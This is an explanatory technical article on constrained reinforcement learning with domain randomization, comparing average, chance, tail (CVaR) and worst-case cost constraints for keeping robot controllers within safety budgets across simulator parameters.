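# Domain randomization for satisfying safety constraints across simulator parameters

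## Constrained reinforcement learning and randomized simulators

Domain randomization trains a robot's controller in simulation so that it also works on the physical machine. A simulator needs values for friction, mass, motor strength and other physical quantities, which engineers rarely know exactly. Domain randomization repeatedly draws these values at random during training, and the controller has to work under all of them. The usual aim is for performance to carry over, so that a robot that walks in simulation also walks on a real floor. A harder aim is for the robot to also stay within a limit on unsafe behaviour, both in simulation and on the real floor. Defining that aim precisely requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the family of methods that learn control by trial and error.

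### Reward, cost and budget

A *policy* is the rule a controller uses to choose an action, or assign probabilities to several actions, based on the robot's current state. Each action earns a numerical *reward*, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

A four-legged robot can be trained to walk in the direction and at the speed an operator commands, with a higher reward the closer its motion is to the command. For a real robot of this kind, the Unitree Go1, *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) adds a *cost*, which is 1 on every step at which any joint is in the outermost 25% of its range of motion and 0 on every other step. The cost is meant to protect the hardware, because legs that swing too far can strike each other even when every joint is within its mechanical limits, and such a collision can damage the robot or make it fall. If an episode, meaning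 one run from start to reset, lasts 1,000 steps and the robot's owner will tolerate 25 steps with a cost of 1 per episode, then the *cost budget*, written $d$, is 25.

The standard formal setting for such a problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ for landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r$, a cost function $c$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of later steps. For a policy $\pi$, the expected total reward and the expected total cost are

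$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le d.$$

A CMDP can have several costs. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a version for its test tasks in which each cost has its own threshold and an acceptable policy must meet all of them.

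The discount in this definition gives little weight to steps late in an episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a charged step at the start counts as 1 and a charged step at time 500 counts as less than 0.01. The running example therefore sets $\gamma = 1$ and stops the sum at the end of the episode, which makes the budget a plain count of steps. The budget also applies to the expected cost, so a policy can meet it even if some episodes go far over. For example, a policy that has no charged steps in nine episodes and then has its joints in the outer zone for 250 steps of the tenth has an average cost of 25, which is within the budget. A CMDP thus limits how much unsafe behaviour occurs on average over many runs, but does not forbid any single event.

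The usual reason for keeping a separate cost, instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward, is that a penalty may not prevent unsafe behavior. In an example from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy with a collision penalty of 100 may still collide if the collision leads to more than 100 units of reward elsewhere, or if the designer got the scale of the penalty wrong. With a separate cost, an engineer can state and check a budget of 25 steps without knowing how the reward is scaled. In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration and released the Safety Gym tasks to measure progress on it.

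### Two ways to solve the constrained problem

Lagrangian methods, or primal-dual methods, turn the budget into a price. The algorithm keeps a number $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, and trains the policy to maximize

$$J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big).$$

Between policy updates it also changes the price, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(C(\pi)-d)\big).$$

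Suppose $\eta = 0.01$ and the walking robot averages 45 penalized steps, 20 over the limit of 25. The penalty per step then rises by 0.2 units of reward, and the next policy updates discourage wide joint swings more strongly. If the average falls to 15, the penalty drops by 0.1. The process settles when the average is at the limit, or when the penalty reaches zero because the policy stays under the limit without it.

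The multiplier often does not settle smoothly. It adds up past excesses, so when the cost comes down to 25 the multiplier is still high and drives the cost further down. The multiplier then decays and the cost climbs back. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this as the behaviour of a badly tuned integral controller, with cost and multiplier oscillating a quarter of a cycle apart. They added two terms to the update, one for the current excess and one for how fast the cost is changing, which greatly reduced the oscillations on Safety Gym tasks. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely recognized problem of methods with a single multiplier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*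 (2026) offers a more general update that also estimates and cancels disturbances to the cost, and includes the older rules as special cases. Its experiments are also all in simulation.

When a robot trains only in a simulator, constraint violations during training hurt nobody. But if training happens to stop near a peak in the swings, the final policy will be over budget.

Constraint-rectified policy optimization, introduced in *CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020), uses no multiplier. Before every update, the algorithm estimates the current policy's expected cost. If the estimate is within the budget plus a small tolerance, the algorithm takes one step to raise reward, ignoring cost. Otherwise, it takes one step to lower cost, ignoring reward. If several costs are over their limits, it picks any one of them to lower. The walking robot's policy would get better at tracking commands until it averaged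 a little over 25 charged steps, spend one or more updates pulling its joints in, and then return to tracking. This approach avoids having to initialize or tune a multiplier, as well as the delay while an outdated one decays.

Xu and colleagues also proved that after $T$ updates of CRPO, both the shortfall in reward and the excess over the budget are at most of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, plus an error that shrinks as the neural network gets wider. The best rate they cite for the excess under a primal-dual method is $1/T^{1/4}$. To halve the bound, CRPO needs four times as many updates and the primal-dual method sixteen times as many. In their experiments on two small simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, CRPO held the cost almost exactly at the limit, while the primal-dual baseline drifted above and below the limit before ending up within it. That baseline used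 the plain multiplier update with a tuned step size, so the comparison doesn't show how CRPO would perform against the damped version of Stooke and colleagues.

When incurring more cost would increase reward, the correct solution holds the cost exactly at the limit, which leaves no margin for simulator error. With a limit of 25 charged steps, a policy that averages 25 in the simulator exceeds the limit in reality if the simulator undercounts by even one step, regardless of which solver produced the policy.

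### Randomizing the simulator

A simulator undercounts when its physics differ from real physics, a difference called the *sim-to-real gap*. Domain randomization treats the unknown physical quantities as variables. We write $\xi$ for one complete setting of these variables, such as values for a friction coefficient, a body mass and a motor gain. Training draws $\xi$ from a set of allowed settings, the randomization range $\Xi$, with probabilities given by the randomization distribution $\mu$.

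1. At the start of an episode, draw a value of $\xi$ from $\mu$ and set the simulator to it.
2. Run the current policy to the end of the episode with $\xi$ fixed, and record the states, actions, rewards and costs. The policy does not receive $\xi$ as an input.
3. Pool the records of many such episodes, each with its own $\xi$, and use them all together for an update of the policy.
4. Go back to step 1 with the updated policy.

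Domain randomization takes very little new code. *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots* (Tiboni, Protopapa and colleagues, 2023) points out that an existing learning algorithm only needs to draw new simulator parameters at the start of each training episode. The engineering effort comes earlier. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team first builds a simulator close to the real machine and calibrates it, so that random variation around the calibrated model may include the real one.

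The policy does not observe $\xi$, so it can either act in a way that is acceptable on any floor or infer the kind of floor from the first steps and adapt. Adapting requires memory, and Chen and colleagues stress its importance. A recurrent neural network carries information from step to step, so it can infer the friction from how the feet have been slipping. A policy that reacts only to the present state has much less information about the friction.

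When the problem includes a cost, the natural extension is to average both quantities over the draws:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_{\xi}(\pi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big]\le d,$$

where the subscript marks the parameter value at which the simulator runs. Either solver works on this problem without modification, because pooled data yield one estimate of reward and one of cost, exactly as data from a single simulator would.

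Chen and colleagues credit domain randomization to work by Sadeghi and Levine in 2016, Tobin and colleagues in 2017, Peng and colleagues in 2018 and a team at OpenAI in 2018. Some of the early work varied what a camera sees. Sadeghi and Levine trained vision-based controllers for a small quadcopter entirely on rendered scenes with heavily randomized settings. Other work varied the dynamics. The OpenAI team varied both, randomizing friction coefficients and object appearance for a robot hand that turns objects in its fingers. The safety budgets defined above depend mainly on the dynamics. Much of this work aimed for *zero-shot transfer*, in which the policy runs on the real machine with no prior training there.

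Faster simulators then removed most of the computational burden. A modern simulator runs thousands of copies of a robot on one graphics processor. Since the copies have to run anyway, giving each one its own friction and mass adds little work. Ji and colleagues built part of their test collection on such a simulator, Isaac Gym, to collect safety data in parallel. As and colleagues ran 200 million training steps in under an hour on a single consumer graphics card. A physical robot taking 50 steps a second would need about 46 days of continuous walking to match that. At 1,000 steps an episode, the simulated run has room for 200,000 separate draws of $\xi$. As and colleagues call domain randomization the de facto tool for moving policies from simulation to reality, and attribute its popularity to its simplicity.

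### Why a budget met in simulation might hold in reality

The case for expecting such a policy to be safe on the real robot rests on three premises.

1. The real system behaves like the simulator at some parameter value $\xi^\star$ inside the range $\Xi$. This is the *coverage assumption*.
2. At every value $\xi$ in the range, the policy's expected cost is within the budget: $C_{\xi}(\pi)\le d$.
3. The cost, and the way of measuring it, are the same in simulation and in reality.

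The policy's expected cost on the real system therefore equals $C_{\xi^\star}(\pi)$, which is at most $d$. Only in that sense is the policy safe in reality. The logic is sound, and its great advantage is that nobody has to know $\xi^\star$. An engineer who doesn't know how slippery a warehouse floor is may still be confident that its friction lies between 0.4 and 1.0. A policy that keeps to 25 charged steps at every friction in that interval will also keep to 25 on the warehouse floor, provided that the simulator and the real system differ only in friction.

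Chen and colleagues model the simulator as a set of decision processes, one for each parameter setting. Their coverage assumption is that the real environment is a member of this set, though the learner does not know which one. They prove that a policy with memory, trained to maximize average reward, loses little compared with the best policy for the real environment. If the set is finite and its members are clearly distinguishable, the loss grows only with the cube of the logarithm of the episode length.

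The result is encouraging for performance, but the theory covers reward and not cost, and its reasoning does not carry over to a cost budget. A policy that takes 50 steps to discover that the floor is slippery gives up little reward over a long episode, but it can use up the entire cost budget of 25 in those steps. The proof also requires that the robot can get from any state to any other in a bounded expected time. A fall that breaks a leg violates this condition, and without it the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the episode.

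The premise that costs are the same in simulation and on the real system gets less attention, partly because it is built into the notation. In the formal setup of As and colleagues, the real and simulated environments share their states, actions, rewards, costs and starting distribution, and differ only in their dynamics. On hardware, someone has to ensure this. They give this as their reason for basing the Go1's cost on joint positions, which the robot measures accurately and directly. For their second test machine, a remote-controlled race car, the cost of hitting an obstacle depends on the car's kinetic energy, and hence on its speed, which they had to estimate by filtering position data from a motion-capture system. A simulator has the exact speed at every step. An estimate that lags during hard braking would give a different cost for the same collision, even if the simulated physics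 were perfect.

Training itself still has to keep the robot within the budget at every value of $\mu$ in the range. The randomized problem above does not require this, because it constrains only the average over $\mu$. A robot that averages 100 charged steps on the slipperiest tenth of floors and 10 on the rest has an overall average of 19, which satisfies a budget of 25 even though the robot far exceeds it on the slipperiest floors.

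## What it means for a cost budget to hold across a range of parameters

An engineer who wants more than an average cost within budget could limit the number of floors on which the cost exceeds the budget, require the average cost over only the worst floors to stay within budget, or require the cost to stay within budget on every floor. The same policy can meet some of these requirements and fail others.

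Suppose the walking robot may walk on any of five floors, with friction coefficients of 1.0, 0.85, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.4, and the simulator draws each with equal probability. An engineer runs the trained policy for many episodes on each floor and averages the number of charged steps. The expected costs are 5, 5, 10, 20 and 85, from the grippiest floor to the slipperiest. The budget $d$ is 25, as before.

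### Four requirements

The *average constraint* is the one in the randomized problem:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big]\le d.$$

The five costs add up to 125, so their average is exactly 25 and the policy passes.

A *chance constraint* limits how often the policy goes over budget. The engineer picks a tolerated fraction $\delta$ and requires

$$\Pr_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C_\xi(\pi)>d\big]\le\delta.$$

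The example policy is over budget on one floor in five, so it passes with $\delta=0.2$ and fails with $\delta=0.1$. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) apply the same idea by training image classifiers to withstand all but a stated fraction of small changes to an image. A chance constraint does not account for how far a policy exceeds the budget. If the example policy's cost on the slipperiest floor were 850 instead of 85, it would still pass with $\delta=0.2$.

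The *tail constraint* does depend on the size of the excess. Here the engineer picks a fraction $\beta$ and averages the cost over the worst $\beta$ of parameter values. This average is the *conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, a measure that robotics borrowed from finance. The requirement is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta\big(C_\xi(\pi)\big)\le d,\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(X)=\min_{z}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[z+\tfrac{1}{\beta}\max(0,\,X-z)\Big].$$

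With $\beta=0.4$, the tail consists of the two slipperiest floors, whose costs average 52.5, more than twice the budget. The formula gives the same result at $z=20$, where $20+0.2\times 65/0.4=52.5$, and no other $z$ gives a lower value. The formula also works when the tail includes only part of a floor's probability. The worst 30% includes all of the probability of the floor that costs 85 and half the probability of the floor that costs 20, for an average of 63.3.

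Authors label the fraction differently. The survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) uses $\beta$ for the size of the tail, as above. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses the complement, so level 0 is the plain average and level 1 is the worst case. "CVaR at 0.9" can therefore refer to the worst 90% of cases or the worst 10%.

The *worst-case constraint* is the simplest to write:

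$$C_\xi(\pi)\le d\quad\text{for every }\xi\in\Xi.$$

The policy fails it, with a highest cost of 85.

### Which requirement implies which

A policy that meets the worst-case constraint also meets the other three. If its cost is at most 25 on every floor, then any average of its costs across floors is also at most 25, and the share of floors over budget is zero.

The tail constraint implies the average constraint, because parameter values outside the tail have costs no higher than those inside it, so including them cannot raise the average. It also implies the chance constraint with $\delta=\beta$. If more than a fraction $\beta$ of the values were over budget, the worst fraction $\beta$ would contain only values over budget, and their average cost would be over budget too.

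Neither the average constraint nor the chance constraint implies the other. The example policy satisfies the average constraint but fails a chance constraint with $\delta=0.1$. If its cost on the slipperiest floor were 850, it would satisfy a chance constraint with $\delta=0.2$ but fail the average constraint, with an average cost of 178.

An engineer can move the tail constraint between the average and the worst case by changing $\beta$. At $\beta=1$, the tail is the whole range, so the constraint applies to the average cost. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the tail average rises toward the highest cost. With five equally likely floors, it reaches that cost at $\beta=0.2$. On a continuous range, the limit can fall short of the worst case because parameter values with zero probability don't affect any average. The limit equals the worst case if cost varies continuously with friction and the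 simulator can draw from every part of the range.

### Why ordinary training delivers only the average

Ordinary constrained training adjusts a single multiplier, the weight on cost, using one pooled cost estimate. OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier*, a documentation page for a safe reinforcement learning library, describes an update based on the mean episode cost across all parallel processes. In a randomized simulator, those episodes come from all five floors. The slipperiest floor is 60 steps over budget, and the others are 20, 20, 15 and 5 steps under, a total of 60. The mean excess is therefore zero, so the multiplier does not change even though the slipperiest floor is over budget.

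When the policy improves on the safe floors, a limit on average cost allows more cost on the slipperiest one. Suppose further training finds a gait that cuts the cost at friction 0.55 from 20 to 0. The cost on the slipperiest floor can then rise from 85 to 105 before the average returns to 25. If moving faster on that floor earns more reward, training pushes the policy to do so. Xu and colleagues' CRPO also allows this because it uses a single pooled estimate of cost.

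In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) used this kind of training for an industrial robot arm that reaches for targets. They randomized the stiffness and damping coefficients of its joints between 10 and 1,000, and assigned a cost whenever a joint reached its safety limit, which ended the episode. Each update used 64 parallel episodes. The cost limit of 0.12 applied to the expected cost over all trajectories, so a stiffness at which the arm often hit its limit would raise the expected cost only in proportion to how often the simulator drew that stiffness.

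Averaging can mislead even more when there are several costs. Suppose the robot has a budget of 25 for wide joint swings and another of 25 for collisions. On half the floors it averages 40 wide swings and 10 collisions, and on the other half 10 wide swings and 40 collisions. Both overall averages are 25, but the robot exceeds one of its budgets on every floor. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie et al., 2026) describes this problem for machine learning in general and points out that the failing cases may belong to particular users.

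### The sampling distribution

The worst-case constraint depends only on the range $\Xi$. The other three also depend on $\mu$, the probabilities with which the simulator draws values from the range. In the example, the four less slippery floors have an average cost of 10, and the slipperiest has a cost of 85. If the simulator draws the slipperiest floor with probability $p$ and divides the remaining probability equally among the others, the average cost is $10(1-p)+85p$, or $10+75p$. This is within the budget only if $p$ is at most 0.2.

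| Probability of the slipperiest floor | Average cost | Probability of a floor over budget | Average over the worst 40% | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.5 | 10% | 34.4 | 85 |
| 20% | 25 | 20% | 52.5 | 85 |
| 30% | 32.5 | 30% | 68.8 | 85 |

The policy and the floors are the same in every row. An engineer could make this policy look comfortably safe on average by drawing the slipperiest floor half as often. Training with the new probabilities could also make the policy worse, because at $p=0.1$ the cost on the slipperiest floor could reach 160 before the average reached 25.

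Seemingly technical choices of $\mu$ can have the same effect. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) mentions uniform, log-uniform and truncated normal distributions as common choices for friction and joint damping. Suppose a policy costs 85 at any friction below 0.5 and 10 at any friction above it, and the range runs from 0.4 to 1.0. A uniform distribution puts 17% of its probability below 0.5, for an average cost of 22.5. A log-uniform distribution, which favours small values, puts 24% there, for an average of 28.3. The policy meets the budget under the uniform distribution but exceeds it under the log-uniform one, without any new information about real floors.

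*Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still scores a policy by its average return over the randomized simulators, and describes the distribution as specifying the variations to which the designer wants the policy to be robust. This accurately describes what training optimizes, but leaves open whether the probabilities also describe the world. As and colleagues treat $\mu$ as a prior belief about the unknown real parameters, and name averaging over dynamics as one reason the simulated cost can understate the real one.

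A tail constraint gives some protection against wrong probabilities. It is equivalent to requiring the average constraint to hold under every distribution that multiplies the probability of any value by at most $1/\beta$. With $\beta=0.4$, that factor is 2.5, so any floor's probability can rise from 0.2 to as much as 0.5. The worst such distribution puts probability 0.5 on each of the two slipperiest floors, and its average is 52.5, the same as the tail average. Akella and colleagues give the general theorem behind this, for a whole class of risk measures. The theorem covers only distributions that give zero probability to whatever $\mu$ gives zero probability, so a floor that the simulator never draws is left out of the calculation at any $\beta$.

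### Chance within an episode

Every formula so far uses $C_\xi(\pi)$, which is itself an average over the episodes that could happen at one parameter value. A policy can therefore satisfy all four requirements even if a few episodes have very high costs, provided that enough low-cost episodes bring the average down. The same is true in a single simulator.

*TRC* (2023), which introduces a method for training with a CVaR constraint, compares two policies that have the same expected cost but different variances. If the system fails whenever an episode's cost passes a certain level, the policy with the higher variance fails more often, but both satisfy the same limits on expected cost.

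A worst-case constraint on expected cost limits the cost of single episodes only weakly. Costs are never negative, so if the expected cost is at most 25 at some friction, the probability that an episode there has a cost of 100 or more is at most one in four. An owner who cannot tolerate a single episode with 100 charged steps needs a different requirement.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) limits the average cost of the worst fraction of episodes. This is also a CVaR constraint, but it averages over episodes that were costly by chance, whereas the tail constraint defined above averages over unfavourable parameter values. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, separate chance within a model of the dynamics from uncertainty about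 which model is correct. They use ordinary expectations for the first and a risk measure for the second. They apply the risk measure at every time step, whereas the tail constraint here applies it once, to the expected cost of a whole episode.

A policy that meets a tail constraint on pooled episodes also meets it across parameter values, but the converse can fail. Of the five floors, the two slipperiest are the worst 40%, and their average cost is 52.5. Their episodes make up 40% of the pool, so the costliest 40% of all episodes must average at least 52.5. A pooled constraint can still miss a rare bad floor, because its tail also includes unlucky episodes from common floors. An engineer can guard against this by applying the tail constraint to the episodes at each parameter value separately, which is stricter than the worst-case constraint.

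### One constraint for every parameter value

With five floors, the worst-case constraint is equivalent to five ordinary constraints, which a CMDP can handle. But friction and joint damping vary continuously, so a range of either contains infinitely many values, each with its own constraint. This makes the optimization problem *semi-infinite*, meaning that it has finitely many unknowns, such as the weights of a policy network, and infinitely many constraints.

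Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, brought this idea to reinforcement learning. In the notation used here, their problem is

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_y(\pi)\le u_y\ \text{ for every } y\in Y,$$

where $Y$ is a closed and bounded set of numbers or vectors, and each $y$ has its own cost function and its own budget $u_y$. One of their examples is an underwater drone that has to finish a task without draining its battery. The energy for each movement depends on salinity, temperature and current, which the operator does not know in advance, and the total has to stay within the battery's capacity under all of them.

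In this model, $y$ changes only the costs and budgets. The dynamics stay fixed, so the drone moves the same way in any water but uses more or less energy. This lets Zhang and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Those frequencies determine every cost, so the problem becomes a linear program with infinitely many constraints. A simulator parameter such as friction also changes the motion, which makes the problem harder because the frequencies change with the parameter and a single set of them is no longer enough. The general form still applies to simulator parameters, with one constraint for each value of $\xi$.

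A shortcut is to check the budget only on a grid of parameter values. Zhang and colleagues call this naive discretization and criticize it for ignoring that cost changes continuously from one value to the next. A fine grid also needs many constraints, since ten values for each of six parameters make a million. A coarser grid needs fewer but can miss violations. In the five-floor example, the cost rises from 20 to 85 steps as friction drops from 0.55 to 0.4, or about 430 steps per unit of friction. If cost can change that fast, a policy that costs 25 at both friction values could cost 57 halfway between them.

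Zhang and colleagues' algorithms instead search for the constraint that the current policy violates most and act on it. The bound on one algorithm's number of iterations still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of $Y$. That algorithm is therefore no better than the grid in theory, but it was far more efficient in their experiments.

The semi-infinite form also shows what is wrong with a single price. In a Lagrangian method for the five-floor problem, each floor can have its own multiplier $\lambda_i$, and training maximizes

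$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big]-\sum_{i=1}^{5}\lambda_i\,\big(C_{\xi_i}(\pi)-d\big).$$

For a continuous range, an integral replaces the sum. With a step size of 0.01, the first update raises the multiplier for the slipperiest floor by 0.6 and leaves the other four at zero because those floors are under budget, whereas the pooled rule would have changed nothing. The average constraint is the special case in which every $\lambda_i$ equals a shared number times the probability of floor $i$. Because the multipliers are linked in this way, floors under budget can offset floors over budget.

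At a solution, under standard regularity conditions, the Lagrange multiplier for a parameter value is zero if the cost there is below the budget. It can be positive only at *binding* values, where the cost equals the budget. Dividing the multipliers by their sum turns them into weights over parameter values, much like a second sampling distribution produced by the optimization. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (2021) derives such a distribution for classifiers facing altered inputs. It rewrites the worst case as infinitely many constraints, whose multipliers form a probability distribution over the alterations.

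Boero and colleagues give a small, extreme example of this concentration. The goal is to bring $\theta$ as close to 1 as possible, by minimizing $(\theta-1)^2$, while keeping $\theta\le x$ for every $x$ between 0 and 1. Only the constraint at $x=0$ matters, so the answer is $\theta=0$ and all the weight falls on that point. A learner that sees only random draws of $x$ will set $\theta$ to the smallest draw, which is slightly too high. With $N$ uniform draws, the error in the optimal value shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. If the distribution has very little probability near zero, the error may shrink only in proportion to $1/\log N$. Similarly, enforcing the budget on every floor drawn in a randomized simulator may still miss the floor that determines the solution.

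Their theory concerns supervised learning, where the data do not depend on the predictor. Their bounds do not apply directly to a robot's policy, because the policy influences which states the robot visits. Even in supervised learning, a method that adjusts Lagrange multipliers may not find the exact constrained solution for a neural network, although Boero and colleagues show that the gap is small for sufficiently flexible models.

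### Which requirement suits which use

The average constraint makes sense for a varied fleet with repairable damage. Suppose one company runs 500 robots on floors whose friction follows $\mu$, and each charged step causes a little wear. The company pays for total wear, and an average of 25 charged steps per episode determines that total, regardless of how the wear is spread across robots. The argument weakens if 500 different customers own the robots. The customer with the slipperiest floor gets 85 charged steps per episode and doesn't benefit from another customer getting only 5.

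A chance constraint fits cases where someone can find and withdraw the failures. A manufacturer that tests every unit may accept that 2% exceed the budget if those units never leave the factory. Robey and colleagues also argue for chance constraints on the grounds that a few rare cases account for much of the performance that worst-case methods lose. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their method beat all the baselines by six percentage points in robustness to 99% of perturbations. Their argument relies on harmful changes to an image occupying tiny regions of a very large space. The parameter values at which a robot exceeds its budget may instead fill one end of a range, such as all floors below a certain friction, and then tolerating a small fraction of failures would not remove the difficulty.

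The tail constraint is for designers who find the average too lax and the worst case too restrictive. Akella and colleagues illustrate both problems with a robot searching a disaster site. The robot may find no acceptable route through the rubble if it plans for the worst case, but planning for the average may lead it to take a route that ends the mission. However, someone has to choose $\beta$, and the same policy can satisfy the constraint with a tail of 40% and violate it with a tail of 10%.

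The case for the worst-case constraint is strongest when there is a single robot and the harm is irreversible. The robot has one true parameter value $\xi^\star$, and if that value is the slipperiest floor, its expected cost is 85 in every episode, even if the policy would do well on other floors. Showing that the robot is safe means showing that $C_{\xi^\star}(\pi)\le d$ without knowing $\xi^\star$, and only the worst-case constraint guarantees this for every $\xi^\star$ in the range. An average or chance constraint supports a weaker conclusion, about a robot whose parameters are drawn from $\mu$, and for one particular machine $\mu$ may be only the designer's guess.

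Requiring a policy to stay within budget at every parameter value can reduce its reward at the less dangerous values. A policy cautious enough for friction 0.4 may walk slowly at friction 1.0 if it cannot tell the floors apart. A single extreme value, however unlikely, can also determine which policies are acceptable. If the designer adds a friction of 0.05 to the range, the only policy within budget on every floor may be one that stands still.

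## Training against the worst parameters instead of the average

To enforce the worst-case constraint, a training algorithm has to estimate the highest expected cost anywhere in the parameter range and change the policy until that estimate is within budget. The formal setting is a *robust constrained Markov decision process*, a CMDP with a set of possible transition functions instead of one. For a randomized simulator, the natural set has one transition function for each parameter value $\xi$ in $\Xi$.

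Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, developed an early deep-learning method for this problem, with two versions. The "robust constraint" version, RC, maximizes reward in one reference simulator with parameters $\xi_0$, but applies the budget to the whole range:

$$\max_\pi\; J_{\xi_0}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{\xi\in\Xi} C_\xi(\pi)\le d.$$

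The "robust return, robust constraint" version, R3C, also scores reward at its worst:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\xi\in\Xi} J_\xi(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{\xi\in\Xi} C_\xi(\pi)\le d.$$

Mankowitz and colleagues consider RC especially useful when changes in the dynamics affect safety much more than performance.

Optimizing only the worst-case reward can miss reward available at other parameter values. Suppose two policies keep within 25 charged steps on every floor, and both earn 600 units of reward on the slipperiest one. On the other floors, the first policy also earns 600, while the second earns 900. The R3C objective rates them equally. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) describes a solution as a policy that is safe under all the dynamics in the set and has the highest worst-case reward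 among such policies. Both policies can fit this description. One way to address this over-conservatism is to require a *best-effort* policy. Such a policy has the highest worst-case reward, and no other policy with that worst-case reward does at least as well at every parameter value and better at some. Choosing the second policy over the first keeps the same guarantee.

### Estimating the worst-case cost one step at a time

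Mankowitz and colleagues' method relies on a *critic*, a neural network that predicts the total cost still to come from a given state. If $V_C(s)$ is that prediction and the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, an accurate critic for a single simulator satisfies

$$V_C(s)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V_C(s')\big].$$

In words, the cost to come is the cost of this step plus the discounted cost to come from the next state. The robust version takes the worst of the possible dynamics at that step:

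$$V_C(s)=c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[V_C(s')\big],$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains the possible distributions of the next state. The right-hand side is the *worst-case cost Bellman operator*, which turns one estimate of $V_C$ into a new one. Each application shrinks the largest difference between any two estimates by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so repeated application converges to a single answer.

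The robot acts only in the reference simulator. At every step, several perturbed simulators, each with its own parameter value, compute where the same action would have led from the same state. Suppose the step has a cost of 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the critic predicts a future cost of 12 from the reference simulator's next state and 11, 15 and 20 from the next states in three perturbed simulators. Ordinary training would move the critic's prediction towards $1+0.99\times 12=12.9$. Robust training uses the highest prediction and moves it towards $1+0.99\times 20=20.8$. R3C trains a second critic for reward in the same way, but uses the lowest prediction.

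The multiplier on cost also follows the worst-case estimate. In the five-floor example, excess cost on the slipperiest floor now raises the multiplier even if costs on the other floors are low.

The perturbed simulators contribute only single steps, each starting from a state the robot reached in the reference simulator. If a slippery floor would make the robot slide for ten steps into an unusual posture, the critic's training data may never include that posture. Mankowitz and colleagues acknowledge that their agent learns to satisfy the constraint in the reference simulator but may not satisfy it in the others, because it has no full trajectories from them.

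### How much the robust versions helped

Mankowitz and colleagues tested the method on six simulated control tasks from the Real-World RL suite. The tasks use a pole on a cart, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. The safety constraints include limits on joint velocity, and the perturbations change physical quantities such as the pole's mass or the length of the walker's thigh.

The researchers first confirmed that policies that ordinary constrained training had kept within their limits in the reference simulator earned less reward and exceeded those limits by more as the physics moved away from that simulator's. They then used each of two standard learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, to train robust policies with three perturbed parameter values, and tested them on nine unseen values, or ten for the four-legged robot. The table gives averages over all tasks and test values. The highest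 possible return, or total reward, is 1,000. The overshoot is how far a policy's average cost exceeds its limit, and is zero for a policy under the limit.

| What training makes robust | Return, D4PG | Overshoot, D4PG | Return, DMPO | Overshoot, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Return only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost only (RC) | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
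| Return and cost (R3C) | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Making only the return robust hardly changed the overshoot, so a policy that still performs well under altered physics isn't necessarily safer. Making the cost robust cut the overshoot by more than a third. R3C also had a higher return than RC with both algorithms, but for D4PG the difference is smaller than the reported spreads, which are between 57 and 93 units of return.

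Even the best policies exceeded the limit on average. On the four tasks that Mankowitz and colleagues describe in most detail, the limits are 0.1 or 0.115, so an average overshoot of 0.10 is about as large as the limit. A policy trained to satisfy the constraint in the worst case can therefore still exceed the limit by a wide margin at parameter values not used in training.

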